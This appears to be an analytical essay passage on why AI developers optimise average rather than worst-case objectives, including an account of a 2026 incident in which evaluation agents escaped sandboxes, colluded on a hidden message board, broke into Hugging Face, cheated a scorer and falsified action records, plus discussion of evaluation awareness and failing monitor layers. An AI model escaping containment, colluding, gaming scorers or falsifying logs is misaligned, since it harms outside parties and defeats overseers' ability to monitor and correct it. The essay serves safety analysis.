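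Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to vetted users even though it gave bad answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models and did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on an audit of misaligned behavior. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that the "expected harm" from known misalignment is low. Expected harm is an average, though it counts disasters in proportion to their severity.

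Release tests are also less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognizes them. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that Anthropic says little about how much the model's behavior changed or in which direction.

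### Which explanations fit the evidence

Developers have said little in public about why they don't train on a tail or worst-group objective, so every explanation involves some inference.

The best-supported explanation is that developers think safeguards outside the model handle rare failures more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues present their classifiers as practical and efficient. Their new system adds less than 1% to computing costs, assuming the older design they retested still adds about 23%. Developers can also update a filter without retraining the main model, and the filter doesn't change the answers it lets through. But Cunningham and colleagues compare filters only with other filters, so it is an inference that developers have weighed them against worst-case training and found them cheaper.

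Some direct evidence also points to commercial pressure. Cunningham and colleagues' complaint about the first system shows that even a refusal rate of 0.38% can matter to a developer. Beam's developers judged their training recipes by Elo rating, which favors a model that is slightly better on most prompts, even if it occasionally fails badly. Zang and colleagues say that evaluations often put too little weight on performance on the worst data source. No developer in these examples says that rankings determined its choice of objective, so that link is an inference.

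A small α requires more samples, which is a good technical reason to avoid extreme tail objectives. Beam's developers preferred a reward that separated the responses in each group more clearly, so they evidently cared about how much the policy could learn from each batch. But this is indirect evidence, and it doesn't explain why developers would avoid milder versions, such as RAD's power weighting.

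Academics, rather than developers, cite disruption to training software as a reason for training on averages. Zang and colleagues write that methods for adjusting the mix of training data can be "expensive or intrusive" in large systems, which depend on high throughput, efficient use of memory and compatibility with standard software. This is plausible for methods that train a specialist model for every data source, but less convincing for their own method, which stores only a few numbers per source, or for Liu and colleagues' risk-conditioned policy, which added little to training time. Both of these methods date from 2026, so developers have had little time to adopt them.

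The claim that the lack of an agreed α or uncertainty set holds developers back is also only an inference. Developers already choose many settings without an agreed standard, including the strength of the KL penalty and the threshold at which a filter blocks an answer. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set several classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in a public dataset. But a badly chosen α can affect all of a model's behavior and may require retraining to fix, while a filter's threshold is easy to change.

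Finally, developers may doubt, with some reason, that robust objectives work. Reweighting can make almost no difference when a large model fits its training data, and the tail-training experiments stop at 8 billion parameters. OpenAI's plans after the July incident are consistent with such doubts, because they mostly concern what the reward models and training data cover rather than how to weight the resulting scores. But OpenAI doesn't say that it considered and rejected other weightings.

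### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Some methods for training reasoning models emphasize the best outcomes, unlike CVaR, which emphasizes the worst. They have the model attempt a problem k times and reward the whole set according to its best attempt. When each attempt is graded as either right or wrong, this objective is pass@k.

The table shows how much a small increase in the single-attempt success rate is worth under three objectives, with k = 8 independent attempts. An increase is always worth 1 under the average.

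| Current success rate | Average | At least one of 8 succeeds | All 8 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 3.8 | 0.0000008 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 3.8 |

Rewarding a model for the best of eight attempts at a problem focuses training on problems it rarely solves. This does almost nothing to raise a 90% success rate, even though a user who asks once would still get a wrong answer one time in ten.

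Rewarding the best of several attempts also favors risky strategies. Suppose one strategy always scores 0.6, while another scores 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. The steady strategy has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.3, but the risky one has the higher expected best score in eight attempts, 0.94 against 0.6.

This makes sense for a mathematical proof or a program with good tests, because a checker can pick out the attempt that worked and the failures waste only computing time. Trying unusual approaches is then worthwhile even if most of them fail.

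An agent that acts without supervision can't discard its failures in the same way, because a deleted file or a sent email has already had its effect. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying a customer's data, eight attempts have a 7.7% chance of doing so at least once. Developers can let an agent practice in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and use only the best result, but this prevents outside harm only if the agent can't get out.

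### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandboxes during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but expected it to help their peers.

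An average score on ExploitGym would not have shown any of this. Among its 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of them may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that fails such a task scores zero whether it gives up or attacks another company. If an agent had fooled the scorer, the average would have gone up.

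The average reward in training was also misleading. OpenAI found that some agents had been rewarded for cheating, which reinforced it. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program gained access to the original and copied it. Counting violations would not have been enough either, because in one training run the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly flat while the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

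A tail objective that used the same reward would also have missed the cheating, because successful cheating scored high and so never entered the tail. A worst-group objective that grouped tasks by difficulty might have made the problem worse, because it would have put more weight on impossible tasks, where cheating was the only way to score. Some tasks in OpenAI's training were impossible by accident. To penalize cheating, the reward has to depend on how an agent gets its result, and OpenAI's planned alignment reward models are meant to score this. The choice between the average and the tail of those scores would matter only once the reward included them.

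### When the layers fail together

Defenders of safeguards outside the model can point out that many of OpenAI's were missing during the evaluation. In preliminary tests, using the software and instructions from OpenAI's products made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI's automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

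The safeguards that were in place still failed, partly because they depended on people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days later. The Hugging Face breach took place between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity again until July 19.

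Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

Faster responses don't help if every layer misses the same dangerous actions. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both layers miss 1 in 10,000. If the second layer misses half of what the first one misses, both miss 1 in 200, which is 50 times as many. Anthropic's first classifiers had a shared weakness because one checked only the prompt and the other checked only the response. The newer system seems to reduce the problem by combining different kinds of detector. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each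 other.

Agents can also interfere with the evidence that monitors use. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification of records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, so its monitors may have been unaffected. But a monitor that relied on the falsified records would have been as vulnerable to the deception as the scorer.

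Finally, one agent's failure can cause others. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. A failure rate measured with isolated agents would not have predicted this. The case for averages in low-stakes settings also depends on developers being able to correct a bad pattern before it does much harm, but here hundreds of agents acted for days without review.

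The incident has influenced other developers' risk assessments. In September 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.
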